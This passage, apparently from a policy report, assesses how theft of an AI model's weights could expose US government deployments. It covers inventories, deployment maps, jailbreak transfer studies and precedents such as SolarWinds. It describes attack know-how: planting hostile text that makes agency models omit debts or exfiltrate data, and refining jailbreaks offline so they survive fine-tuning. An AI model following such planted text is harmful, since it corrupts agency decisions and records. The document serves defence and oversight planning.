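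An ordinary list may miss the AI model, though, because contractors' programs often call a model that runs on a cloud company's servers, and the software the agency receives doesn't contain it. The list may include the small piece of code that makes the connection, which can show which company's service the program calls, but not which version of the model it uses.

An AI bill of materials would fill that gap. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024. Suppliers can use these fields to record a model's developer, version and training data, and the earlier model it derives from. The last of these is the most useful for counting model families because it would link a fine-tuned government edition to its public base model, which neither the inventory nor a conventional bill of materials does.

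The format provides a place for the answer, but a supplier may leave it blank to protect trade secrets. A service that chooses among several models for each request would have to list all of them, and a list delivered with the contract would go out of date the next time the model changed, as a record of StateChat would have. The supplier's list also would not show which documents an agency gives the model or what it lets the model do. An overseer would still need that information from the agency, so a bill of materials would supplement the inventory rather than replace it.

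OMB could get part of the benefit sooner by adding fields for the model, its version and the date of the answer to the inventory form, and by telling agencies to get these details from their contractors. This would not reveal the base model behind every fine-tuned version, but it would have resolved the two Palantir entries at DHS.

### Whether to publish the map

A complete map would also be useful to an attacker, who could see which model the most agencies rely on before deciding which weights to steal. After getting the weights, the attacker could look up which agencies run that version, pick the systems that read text from outsiders, and start with those with access to the most sensitive records. Much of this information is harmless on its own, but a map would save the attacker the work of compiling it.

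One reply is that attackers can already learn a lot without a map. Developers announce their government contracts, and DHS has disclosed that a language model reads ICE's online tips. Attackers can also send the same planted text to many agencies and see where it works, which takes little effort. This reply is stronger for developers' names than for model versions and permissions. An attack sent to many agencies is more likely to be noticed than one aimed at a system known to be vulnerable, and outsiders usually can't find out what a model has permission to do.

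Supporters of publication also point to how outsiders use the data. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the inventories build public trust, help track risks and show suppliers what agencies need. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* used DHS's entries to show that only 16% of the uses built by contractors came with information on model performance. Brookings and FedScoop also used published data to find missing and inconsistent entries. If the inventory were restricted to officials, fewer people would look for such errors, and an agency that relied on the map after a theft might discover them too late.

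The public and attackers mostly need different details. The public needs the developer and the model family to see that many agencies depend on one company. An attacker gains most from the exact version, the data connections and the permissions, which security staff and congressional overseers can use without publication. OMB's existing rules would support publishing the first set and withholding the second. Agencies may withhold details that the law exempts from disclosure, but they must publish the rest of the entry and may not withhold anything just to avoid embarrassment.

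Agencies have sometimes withheld the vendor's name, which is the more useful part of an entry. For four face-recognition uses, ICE entered "Law Enforcement Sensitive" instead, so other agencies can't tell from the public file whether they share the supplier. If there are good reasons to keep a name secret, the agency should at least give it to whoever maintains the full map. The full map would be worth stealing, so whoever maintains it should not store it anywhere that one of the mapped models can search.

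## Working out what one stolen model would expose

A map of model families shows where a theft could matter, but it usually overstates exposure, meaning the number of deployments that a given theft could help an attacker affect. If the map lists 60 deployments of one family, a thief with that family's weights may be unable to affect most of them, because some run versions on which the thief's attack fails and others process nothing written by outsiders. An overseer can estimate exposure by tracing the steps the thief would need to take to get from the copied weights to affecting an agency's decision.

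### From the copied file to the agency's decision

The thief who wants a model to leave a supplier's debts out of a summary has to complete all five steps below. Defenders can do something about every step except the third.

| Step | What must hold | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | The thief reaches a machine that holds them and gets a very large file out unnoticed | Fewer copies, fewer people with access, limits on outgoing data |
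| Identify deployments | The thief learns which agencies run the family and what their systems read | Keeping versions and permissions confidential |
| Find weaknesses offline | The thief has the hardware and skill to run and study the model | Very little, once the file is gone |
| Deliver hostile text | An agency's model reads something the thief can write or alter | Accepting only trusted sources, filtering what comes in |
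| Affect the agency | The model's output changes a decision, a record or a payment | Human approval, narrow permissions, a second source for important facts |

How much the third step adds depends on what attackers can already do through the public service. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models that companies sell as online services, describes automated methods that find a working jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, within about twenty queries. An attacker who can do this hardly needs the weights, but a jailbreak found this way usually works for only one request. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that, as of late 2025, nobody had found a way to produce universal jailbreaks, which work when attached to almost any request, against large frontier models without using some model's weights. Stolen weights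 therefore help most with attacks that must work on documents the thief has never seen, or that take so many trials to refine that a developer would probably notice them on its own service.

At the last step, a misled model that only writes summaries produces a bad summary, which an official might catch. A model that can send messages or change records can do the damage itself. *From Models to Services* cites the InjecAgent test, in which hostile instructions misled an agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, in 24% of attempts. Some of those attempts were aimed at extracting data. The researchers did not need GPT-4's weights, so an agency whose agents read outside text is exposed to this kind of attack even if no one steals the model.

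### What the weights do not give, and how text reaches a classified system

The stolen weights normally contain none of an agency's documents or passwords. When an AI agent looks something up in a case database, the agency's software holds the credentials and makes the connection, so someone running a private copy of the model can't reach the database. The weights also don't give access to an isolated network. To get any of these, the thief needs a separate break-in or has to get the agency's own model to fetch the data and send it out.

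Outside text still reaches isolated networks. Intelligence staff work on intercepted messages, captured documents, foreign news and contractors' files, which they bring onto classified systems on checked media or through devices that pass data in only one direction. The checks mainly look for malicious software, so a misleading paragraph could pass them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* reports that the CIA is using AI to help analyse foreign countries' plans and intentions, and that its deputy director has spoken of the agency's first autonomous intelligence report. The group does not describe an attack on such a system. But a foreign government that wrote some of the source material is also among the most likely to have stolen the model's weights.

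Isolation limits what the attacker gains. The model cannot send files to the internet, and the attacker gets no reply and may never learn whether the text worked. The attacker can still try to mislead users, for instance by making a summary omit a shipment. Without feedback, the attacker can't adjust a failed attempt, so practising beforehand on a close copy matters more than it would against a public chatbot.

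### Whether an attack carries over within a model family

The thief's copy may not match the agency's model exactly, so the estimate depends on transfer, meaning how well an attack developed on one model works against another. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker in roughly this position, who has the base model but no contact with the fine-tuned version under attack. They took eight open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned each one on five datasets, including general instructions, programming and arithmetic. They then prepared attacks for 100 harmful requests on the base models and tried them on the fine-tuned ones.

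A standard attack prepared on the base model worked on the fine-tuned models 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the base model. When the researchers prepared the same attack directly on the fine-tuned models, it worked 30% to 70% of the time, so an attacker with only the base model would succeed roughly half to two thirds less often. The researchers also designed a method to find attacks that survive fine-tuning, and those attacks worked 63% to 89% of the time. This method relied on other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which a thief could make from stolen weights. Further training on human preferences lowered the success rate only to between 54% and 76%, and a filter for unnatural-looking text made no difference.

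The researchers also propose a defence in which the agency or its supplier secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers. In tests on four of the base models, this cut the success of their own attack to between 18% and 31%. The effect is surprisingly large for a change that makes no difference to the model's answers until fine-tuning starts, so an agency should want someone else to repeat the test before relying on it. The defence would also do little against a thief who took the government edition's own weights.

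These models were small, and the attacks were jailbreaks. A planted paragraph must instead make the model follow an outsider's instructions while it does permitted work. Both kinds of attack probably survive fine-tuning, because it leaves most of the model unchanged, but the percentages may differ.

How much it would help to train the government model separately depends on what makes two models fail on the same prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* by building 150 models of a billion weights each. They trained three base models on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and compared how often each prompt worked.

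Two models from the same initial training run failed on almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, where 1 would mean identical patterns. For two models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a run and 27% of pairs that didn't. These results support separate training as a defence, but the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on a model from a separate run. Those prompts were general-purpose jailbreaks from public collections, though, and separate training would probably protect better against wording that a thief had tuned to one set of weights.

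Each initial run also left a recognisable pattern. Chang and colleagues could identify which of 75 runs a model came from with 98% accuracy, using its responses to 50 randomly chosen prompts. A thief who can query an agency's chatbot might use such a pattern to confirm which model family it belongs to. An overseer could also use it, as a more precise version of the side-by-side comparison a buyer can make when a vendor gives no adequate answer. The study did not cover frontier models or products with filters around them, either of which could make the pattern harder to detect.

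The same relationship holds for larger models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether their internal calculations agreed on which harmless prompts were alike. The more similar the models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. An assessor with the weights of both a government edition and its public relative could measure their similarity in the same way.

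Evidence on later versions is thinner. *REPRO* (2026), a study of automated attacks, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change, but the researchers did not measure how often. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models had closely matching weaknesses, with correlations of around 0.9, whereas a Llama 3 model from Meta was more vulnerable than its Llama 2 predecessors. *JailMeter* (2026) covered 11 attack methods and 12 Llama and GPT models, and found that newer versions were generally harder to break. However, a newer model can be harder to break on average and still have the particular weakness that a thief has found. If the stolen weights belong to the version before or after the one an agency runs, the agency should treat its own version as possibly affected until someone has tested it.

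### How likely a theft is

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, defined the usual scale for the security of model weights in 2024. It has five levels. A developer at Security Level 1 (SL1) can keep out amateurs. One at SL2 can keep out professional hackers looking for easy targets, at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states. SL5 should withstand those states even when the theft is among their top priorities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's security company, Irregular, lists the number of distinct ways to attack as 38, and the RAND team estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each.

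Outsiders can only estimate which security levels developers have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. A later RAND report about protecting the ideas behind models is consistent with this estimate. It suggests that most frontier developers may already be taking the measures that the lower levels require. The highest level is still being defined, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied included a commitment to strengthen security as models become more dangerous, but such a commitment is weak evidence of the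 security a company has today.

If the talk's estimate is about right, a criminal group would struggle to steal a frontier model's weights, but a leading intelligence service that made them a priority could probably get them. Such a service also has the most interest in the material that government models process.

Model weights have leaked before. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with approved researchers, and in 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, because other people already had copies. Government editions could leak the same way, since copies may sit on the servers of a cloud company, a contractor and the agency itself.

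In two intrusions at Anthropic in 2026, the intruders did not obtain model weights. In one, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model the company had restricted. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they guessed its online location from naming conventions revealed in a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company. They could send the model prompts, but Anthropic could still cut off their access, which it could not do to someone with a copy of the weights.

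The other came to light in October, when the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software and reached pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access to such systems but said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing. Neither company's account describes a theft of weights, but the incident makes the early stages of one look easier, because internal messages can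 help an intruder choose which employees and machines to target next.

None of this gives a yearly probability of theft. Counting known thefts would not give one either, because a developer may discover a theft late or never.

### Why distillation does not take the weights

Officials and reporters also use the word "steal" for collecting a model's output through large numbers of requests. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of what NSA's notice calls "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". MeriTalk reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies spread millions of requests over many accounts and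 platforms, according to CyberScoop.

In distillation, a company collects one model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Toner (2026) told the Senate that developers routinely do this with their own models, and that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. An outsider who distills a model receives its text, while the original weights stay on the developer's servers. The new model has its own weights, often in a different number and arrangement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that such campaigns do not reproduce the full abilities of the American models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

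A distillation campaign may give an attacker a rough substitute for a model on which to rehearse an attack, though not an exact copy. Angell and colleagues tested this with three pairs of open-weight models from different developers. In each pair, they trained one model on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, along with its own refusals of harmful requests. Attacks prepared on the trained model then worked better against the model it had imitated than they had before the training. Preparing these attacks required no suspicious requests to the imitated model, so a developer watching for harmful prompts would have seen nothing unusual. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards outside the model. An overseer should record a distillation campaign separately from a theft of weights, because the developer can still detect and block distillation, and it is unlikely to produce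 as close a match as stolen weights would.

### Counting the exposed deployments

Suppose an overseer has mapped 100 deployments and wants to know how many would be exposed if a thief took the most widely used family. The figures here are invented to show the method. Of the 100, 60 use the stolen family. Half of those run versions on which the attack works, which leaves 30. Of these, 40% read material from outsiders, leaving 12, and a quarter of the 12 can act without a person's approval. The theft exposes three deployments to harm that no human stands in the way of. As a formula:

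100 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3

Because the shares are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the answer. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Starting value | If lower | If higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share using the stolen family | 60% | 30% gives 1.5 | 90% gives 4.5 |
| Share of those on which the attack works | 50% | 10% gives 0.6 | 90% gives 5.4 |
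| Share of those that read outsiders' material | 40% | 10% gives 0.75 | 80% gives 6 |
| Share of those that act without approval | 25% | 5% gives 0.6 | 75% gives 9 |

The answer is practically zero if every assumption is at its low value and about 49 if every one is at its high value. An overseer can narrow most of this range by asking agencies questions they can answer, such as what a system reads and whether it needs approval to act. It is harder to learn how many versions the attack would work on. The table's 10% and 90% are close to the lowest and highest average rates, 9% and 89%, at which the standard and purpose-built attacks carried over in tests by Tan and colleagues. But those are success rates for individual prompts, and an attacker can try more than one. If five different attacks each had an independent 30% chance against a deployment, at least one would succeed 83% of the time.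 Real attempts are not independent, because a version that resists one attack will often resist similar ones. Each extra attempt also gives the agency another chance to notice.

Each share also has to be measured among the deployments left after the previous step, not among all 100. Perhaps a quarter of all 100 deployments act without approval, but half of those that read outsiders' material do, because agencies like to automate the sorting of incoming mail. If the last step uses half rather than a quarter, it leaves six deployments instead of three.

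The nine deployments that require approval are also at risk. The official who approves a summary may see nothing wrong, because a summary that omits a debt looks the same as one with no debt to report. If reviewers would miss the manipulation in a third of the nine, the total would rise from three to six. ICE's tip-sorting tool would be among the nine if it ran on the stolen model family and the attack worked on it.

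Some of this exposure exists before any theft. If attackers using only the public service could already find attacks that work on 10% of the versions, an average of 0.6 deployments would be exposed, and the theft would raise that to 3. Requiring approval or restricting what a model reads lowers both figures, and an agency can usually do either much sooner than it can change models. The deployments to start with depend on what each can do, so one that pays invoices deserves attention before two that only file letters.

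## Comparing the risk with earlier failures of shared software

Nobody can check such an estimate against experience yet, because no attacker is publicly known to have used stolen model weights against a government. But governments have relied on shared software for decades, and some of it has failed badly. The most useful cases are a compromised SolarWinds update in 2020, a stolen key that gave attackers access to Microsoft mailboxes in 2023, and a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in 2024. Security specialists were arguing about the danger of shared software long before these incidents.

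### The 2003 warning about Microsoft

In September 2003, Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and several other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a report that blamed the internet's fragility on Microsoft's dominance and the complexity of its code. Geer then lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

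Geer put the argument more briefly in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), which printed his essay with a reply. He wrote that only two kinds of computer attack could threaten a whole country. One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as the GPS satellites, whose operators can protect it by paying for layers of defence and spare equipment. The other is a cascade, in which each captured computer goes on to attack others. A cascade spreads most easily when all the computers are alike, because the attacker doesn't have to adapt the attack. Microsoft had a near-monopoly on the desktop and Windows had many security holes, so an attacker who found one could use it almost everywhere. Geer saw no remedy except a mixture of platforms. He also warned that professionals could practise unnoticed among the constant amateur attacks while they waited to strike.

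A frontier model shares features of both. Its weights are a unique asset that the developer can guard, and the deployments that run them are identical platforms. The comparison is weakest for cascading failures. A paragraph planted in a letter to a tax office does not normally spread to a hospital, so the thief has to deliver it to each agency separately, unless one agency's model writes text that another agency's model reads.

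### Why others disagreed

Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that diversity costs money. Organisations standardise to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, and they would have to develop their own applications for each platform if they used several. He pointed out that an airline does not buy many types of aircraft to reduce the chance of a design defect grounding its whole fleet. He also thought that computers already differed where it mattered, in their antivirus software and firewalls.

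Others doubted that diversity would improve security even if organisations paid for it. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) argued that an office running two systems might avoid a rare but devastating failure, but its staff would have to watch both for flaws. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quoted the sceptic Gartenberg, who expected attackers to follow users to any system that became popular, as virus writers had done with the Macintosh in the early 1990s.

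Bradner (2004) accepted Geer's reasoning but called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". An organisation using operating systems from ten unrelated vendors would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but Bradner could not see how anyone would find more than three.

The cost argument is weaker for AI models than it was for operating systems, at least for simple chatbots. The State Department replaced the model behind StateChat in less than two weeks, and it could hardly have replaced Windows that quickly. Moving an agent that staff have spent months adjusting to one model would cost more. Bradner's point about numbers still applies. Four developers dominate the US record, so even an equal split among them would leave a quarter of deployments on the stolen model family, and an attack that also worked on other developers' models would affect more.

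### How later writers refined both sides

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) revised an argument he had helped to make. He still thought monoculture was dangerous but found three flaws in the original analysis. First, computers running the same system differ in their networks, settings and defences, which he thought explained why the Storm worm had infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. Third, two systems are little better than one, and may be worse if breaking into either gives an attacker the whole network. Schneier concluded that protecting the existing infrastructure mattered even more than diversifying it.

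The Storm figures, at most about 1%, are reassuring only about indiscriminate attacks. A worm uses the same attack everywhere and fails wherever a local difference blocks it, but an intelligence service targeting one ministry can study that ministry's defences and adapt.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University (and not to be confused with Bruce Schneier), approached the problem by separating kinds of attack. The US Air Force was about to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and asked for advice. After a workshop in October 2007, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported that the effect of a monoculture depends on what the attacker exploits:

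- Configuration attacks use mistakes in how someone set a system up. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and lock it.
- Technology attacks use flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, since every copy has the same flaws.
- Trust attacks use one captured machine to reach others that trust it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can start with whichever machine is weakest.

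Configuration mistakes, technology attacks and trust attacks all have counterparts in an agency's use of AI. Giving a model permission to read files it doesn't need is a configuration mistake, and an agency with one model has fewer permissions to check than an agency with several. The thief's planted paragraph is a technology attack. A trust attack could begin with a misled agent whose reports other agents accept without checking. Buying from more vendors would therefore help against the planted paragraph, but could make configuration mistakes and trust attacks harder to prevent.

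The workshop report advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture while adding artificial diversity, which means automatically making each copy of a program slightly different inside without changing what it does. Windows Vista put parts of the operating system at random places in memory, so an attack that relied on their exact location would usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Some attacks could still succeed by chance, and a crash is itself harmful if the service has to stay up. Even so, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called the combination of monoculture and artificial diversity a "very sensible defense". Geer also claimed "total vindication" when Microsoft announced the feature in 2006, so by then the two sides were close to agreement.

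The nearest equivalent for AI is the defence that Tan and colleagues tested, in which a supplier secretly rearranges a model's weights before fine-tuning. The software version has the advantage that a crash alerts operators to a problem, whereas a model that resists a planted paragraph produces a normal summary, so nobody learns of the attempt.

### SolarWinds: a poisoned update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, made Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company's network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The intruders first added test code to Orion to see whether they could. From February 2020, they put a hidden backdoor, a program that lets an intruder in remotely, into a file that SolarWinds later included in its updates. Customers then installed the backdoor along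 with updates from a supplier they trusted.

Nearly 18,000 customers received a poisoned update, but SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimated that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.6%. Because the 18,000 figure counts downloads, it includes some customers who could not have been affected. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2021) said in a joint statement in January 2021 that investigators had so far identified fewer than ten federal agencies among the victims of follow-on activity.

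The percentage is small for a different reason from Storm's. Local defences stopped some of the worm's infections, whereas the Russian service mostly chose which customers to exploit, and it chose high-value targets such as the federal government. An agency that is reassured by the 0.6% is assuming that it would be no more likely a target than the average customer.

The security company FireEye discovered the campaign, not SolarWinds or the government. It detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the intruders first inserted the backdoor code. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), FireEye told SolarWinds, and Microsoft told several agencies that intruders had entered their unclassified systems. CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies on December 13,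 and three days later the National Security Council activated a group to coordinate the response. GAO later found that agencies had often been slow to share information with one another, and that evidence was limited because they had kept different data.

### Exchange Online: one stolen key

Microsoft's Exchange Online hosts email for companies and governments. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues an authentication token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail service opens the mailbox if the signature is valid, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which has ties to the Chinese government, forged tokens with a key Microsoft had created in 2016.

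Microsoft had made that key for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. But because of a flaw in how Exchange Online checked passes, the mail service also accepted those signed with a consumer key for business and government accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation, concluded that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The group used this access on only 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

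The first known access was on May 15, 2023. The State Department noticed it a month later because its security staff had built their own alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The department told Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took until June 26 to realise that someone was forging login tokens. By the next day, it had disabled the key used to forge them.

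Telling the victims took longer:

| Date in 2023 | Who learned of the intrusion |
|---|---|
| June 16 | Microsoft, from the State Department |
| June 19 | A British organisation, from Microsoft |
| June 23 | The Commerce Department, from Microsoft |
| From July 4 | Individual account holders, from Microsoft |
| July 11 | The public, from Microsoft's blog |

Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it had confirmed more details, and gave fuller briefings after CISA approached it. Some victims took Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, and learned what had happened from the FBI a month later. The Commerce Department lacked the premium licence, so it could not examine its own past records. Microsoft first told the department that the group took data on June 21, but its logs later showed access from June 6.

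Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and confirmed none when the Board reported in March 2024. The company had published a probable explanation in September 2023. It soon realised that it lacked the evidence, but did not correct the statement for six months. Microsoft suspects a connection with a 2021 intrusion by the same group. If that is right, the group may have held the key for about two years before anyone saw it in use.

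Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumer and government accounts, but one flaw in the checks made the separation worthless. This is the detail most relevant to AI, because a government edition of a model can likewise have its own name, servers and logins and still be vulnerable to an attack prepared on the public weights. In both cases, only a test would reveal the problem.

The case also lends some support to the view that diversity is hard to manage. Microsoft's systems used several software libraries to check passes, and the Board found that this variety made the checks harder to apply correctly and to repair quickly.

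### CrowdStrike: a failure without an attacker

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that works deep inside Windows. The company regularly sends it content updates so that it can recognise new methods of attack. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates contained an error. The Hacker News (2024) explains that the main cause was a mismatch in the number of inputs that different parts of the software handled, which the company's checks had missed. Falcon tried to read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed.

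CrowdStrike's update disabled more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Users could tell something was wrong because their computers stopped working. Recovery was also fairly quick. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29. The company published that analysis on August 6, less than three weeks after the outage, whereas after nine months Microsoft was still looking for the cause of its key theft. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* states that an attacker could not have used the flaw to take control of a machine.

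This case illustrates Geer's argument. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that Linux and macOS computers did not use the faulty file, so organisations with a mix of systems kept some of them running. The outage also weakens a reply to Geer. Aucsmith and Schneier had both counted on differences in security software to protect computers that were otherwise alike, but the computers that failed here all ran the same security software. An agency that buys models from three companies and puts the same filter in front of all of them has the same problem, because a fault in the filter would affect all three.

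A theft of a model's weights could indirectly cause a similar outage if officials responded by ordering every agency to switch the model off on the same day. Work would then stop at agencies that had no other way to do it.

### What carries over to stolen weights

In each of these cases, one supplier's failure reached many customers who had done nothing unusual. Government users of shared AI models depend on a single supplier in the same way. The two espionage cases also show how patient an intelligence service can be. The Russian service rehearsed before it placed its backdoor, and the Board notes that industry links Storm-0558 to break-ins at Google in 2009 and the security company RSA in 2011. Google found that the group behind the 2009 campaign had looked for the source code of login systems and for the engineers who wrote it. A service this patient would probably study a stolen model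 for months before using what it found.

A theft of model weights is less dangerous on its first day than the SolarWinds backdoor or the theft of the Microsoft key. The backdoor let attackers into a network, and the key let them read mail immediately. Stolen weights give knowledge that the thief must still turn into an attack, so defenders have time to act if they know about the theft.

The stolen key was easier to deal with than a stolen model would be. After Microsoft disabled it, the group almost immediately turned to phishing, which suggests that it had lost its access. Any later attempt to use the key also exposed the group, because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it. A developer cannot disable a copied model, and the thief can keep searching it for new weaknesses for as long as agencies run the same or closely related weights.

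Stolen source code is a closer match than any of the three main cases. In early 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had reached some of its source code repositories. The Board mentioned this intrusion but did not investigate it. Source code, like weights, lets a thief look for flaws in private without opening any customer's account. The main difference is that programmers who find a faulty line of code can correct it and send every customer a patch, whereas a model's weights usually contain no single faulty number to correct. A developer can quickly add a filter for a known planted paragraph, or train the model to resist it, but different wording may exploit the same weakness.

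An attack with stolen weights would also leave less for investigators to find. Customers discovered both espionage campaigns because the intruders had to enter the victims' own systems. With stolen weights, an agency would see nothing until the hostile text arrived, and that text would look like an ordinary letter or report. The developer might have records of the copying, though Microsoft's experience with its key shows that even a large company may lack them.

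An agency that keeps what its model read and wrote will still have the planted text. Once one victim recognises the wording, others can search for it, much as the State Department's alert led Microsoft to 21 more organisations. The Board recommended that cloud companies give customers access logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. Six months of logs would have covered the known mailbox intrusions in 2023 but not the first poisoned code at SolarWinds, so an agency worried about a patient attacker should keep its records longer.

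### Which precedent fits a deployment

An assessor can use the table below to choose a precedent, and one deployment may match several rows. For instance, if ICE's tip-sorting tool runs on a model that the public also uses, it belongs in the fourth row because anyone can write to it. It also belongs in the third if officers could no longer sort urgent tips without it.

| What the assessor finds | Closest precedent | What to copy from it | Where it could mislead |
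|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier can send software or a new model straight into the agency's systems | SolarWinds | Test updates separately first, and watch for unexpected outgoing connections | Copying weights does not let a thief change what the supplier sends |
| The supplier's cloud holds the agency's prompts and files | Exchange Online | Get logs that agency staff can read, and test whether public credentials work on government accounts | Stolen weights open no accounts, and the supplier cannot disable them |
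| Important work stops if the model stops | CrowdStrike | Release updates in stages, and keep another way to do the work | A theft causes no outage unless someone switches the model off |
| The edition shares the public model's weights, or may do, and reads outsiders' text | Stolen source code, with SolarWinds as a guide to the attacker's patience and choice of targets | Keep what the model read and wrote, and search it when another agency reports an attack | A developer cannot patch a model as precisely as a program |
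| The edition shares the public model's weights but reads only text that staff wrote | The Storm worm, which most possible victims escaped | Check the restriction again whenever someone connects a new source of data | The worm was indiscriminate, while a thief may choose this agency and look for another way in |
| Several suppliers' models sit behind the same filter | CrowdStrike, where the security software was the shared part | Count the filter as a shared component, and test what happens when it fails | A filter that misses an attack may give no sign of it, unlike a crash |

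## Reading a cloud security accreditation for what it leaves out

US agencies need a security accreditation before they put their data into a commercial cloud service, and most government editions of AI models are cloud services. The accreditation covers theft of some copies of a model's weights and leaves out others, depending on the assessment boundary, which is the set of components that the security assessment examines.

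### Who certifies the service and who accepts the risk

FedRAMP, a program within the General Services Administration (GSA), assesses the security of a cloud service once so that each agency doesn't have to start from nothing. A company that passes receives a certification. An agency that wants to use the service must still grant its own authorization to operate (ATO), accepting the risk for its own system. FedRAMP used to call its approval an "authorization" but changed the word to avoid confusion with the agency's decision, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

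Agencies are supposed to presume that a certification is adequate. FedRAMP (2026) bars them from requiring more security information from a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies the program. Staff may ask general questions about the certification documents, but an agency will probably need that finding before it can require a written list of everyone who holds a copy of the weights.

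On June 24, 2026, FedRAMP replaced a scattered collection of guidance with the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which it intends to keep stable through the end of 2028, as MeriTalk reported. Companies can currently seek either Rev5 certification, the older type, which relies mainly on documented plans, or 20x certification, which relies mainly on measured results. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) lists January 1, 2027, as the date the new rules bind everyone and June 11, 2027, as the last day for new Rev5 applications. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification at Class C only in November 2026, so reviewers will see many certificates from the older and pilot versions for some time.

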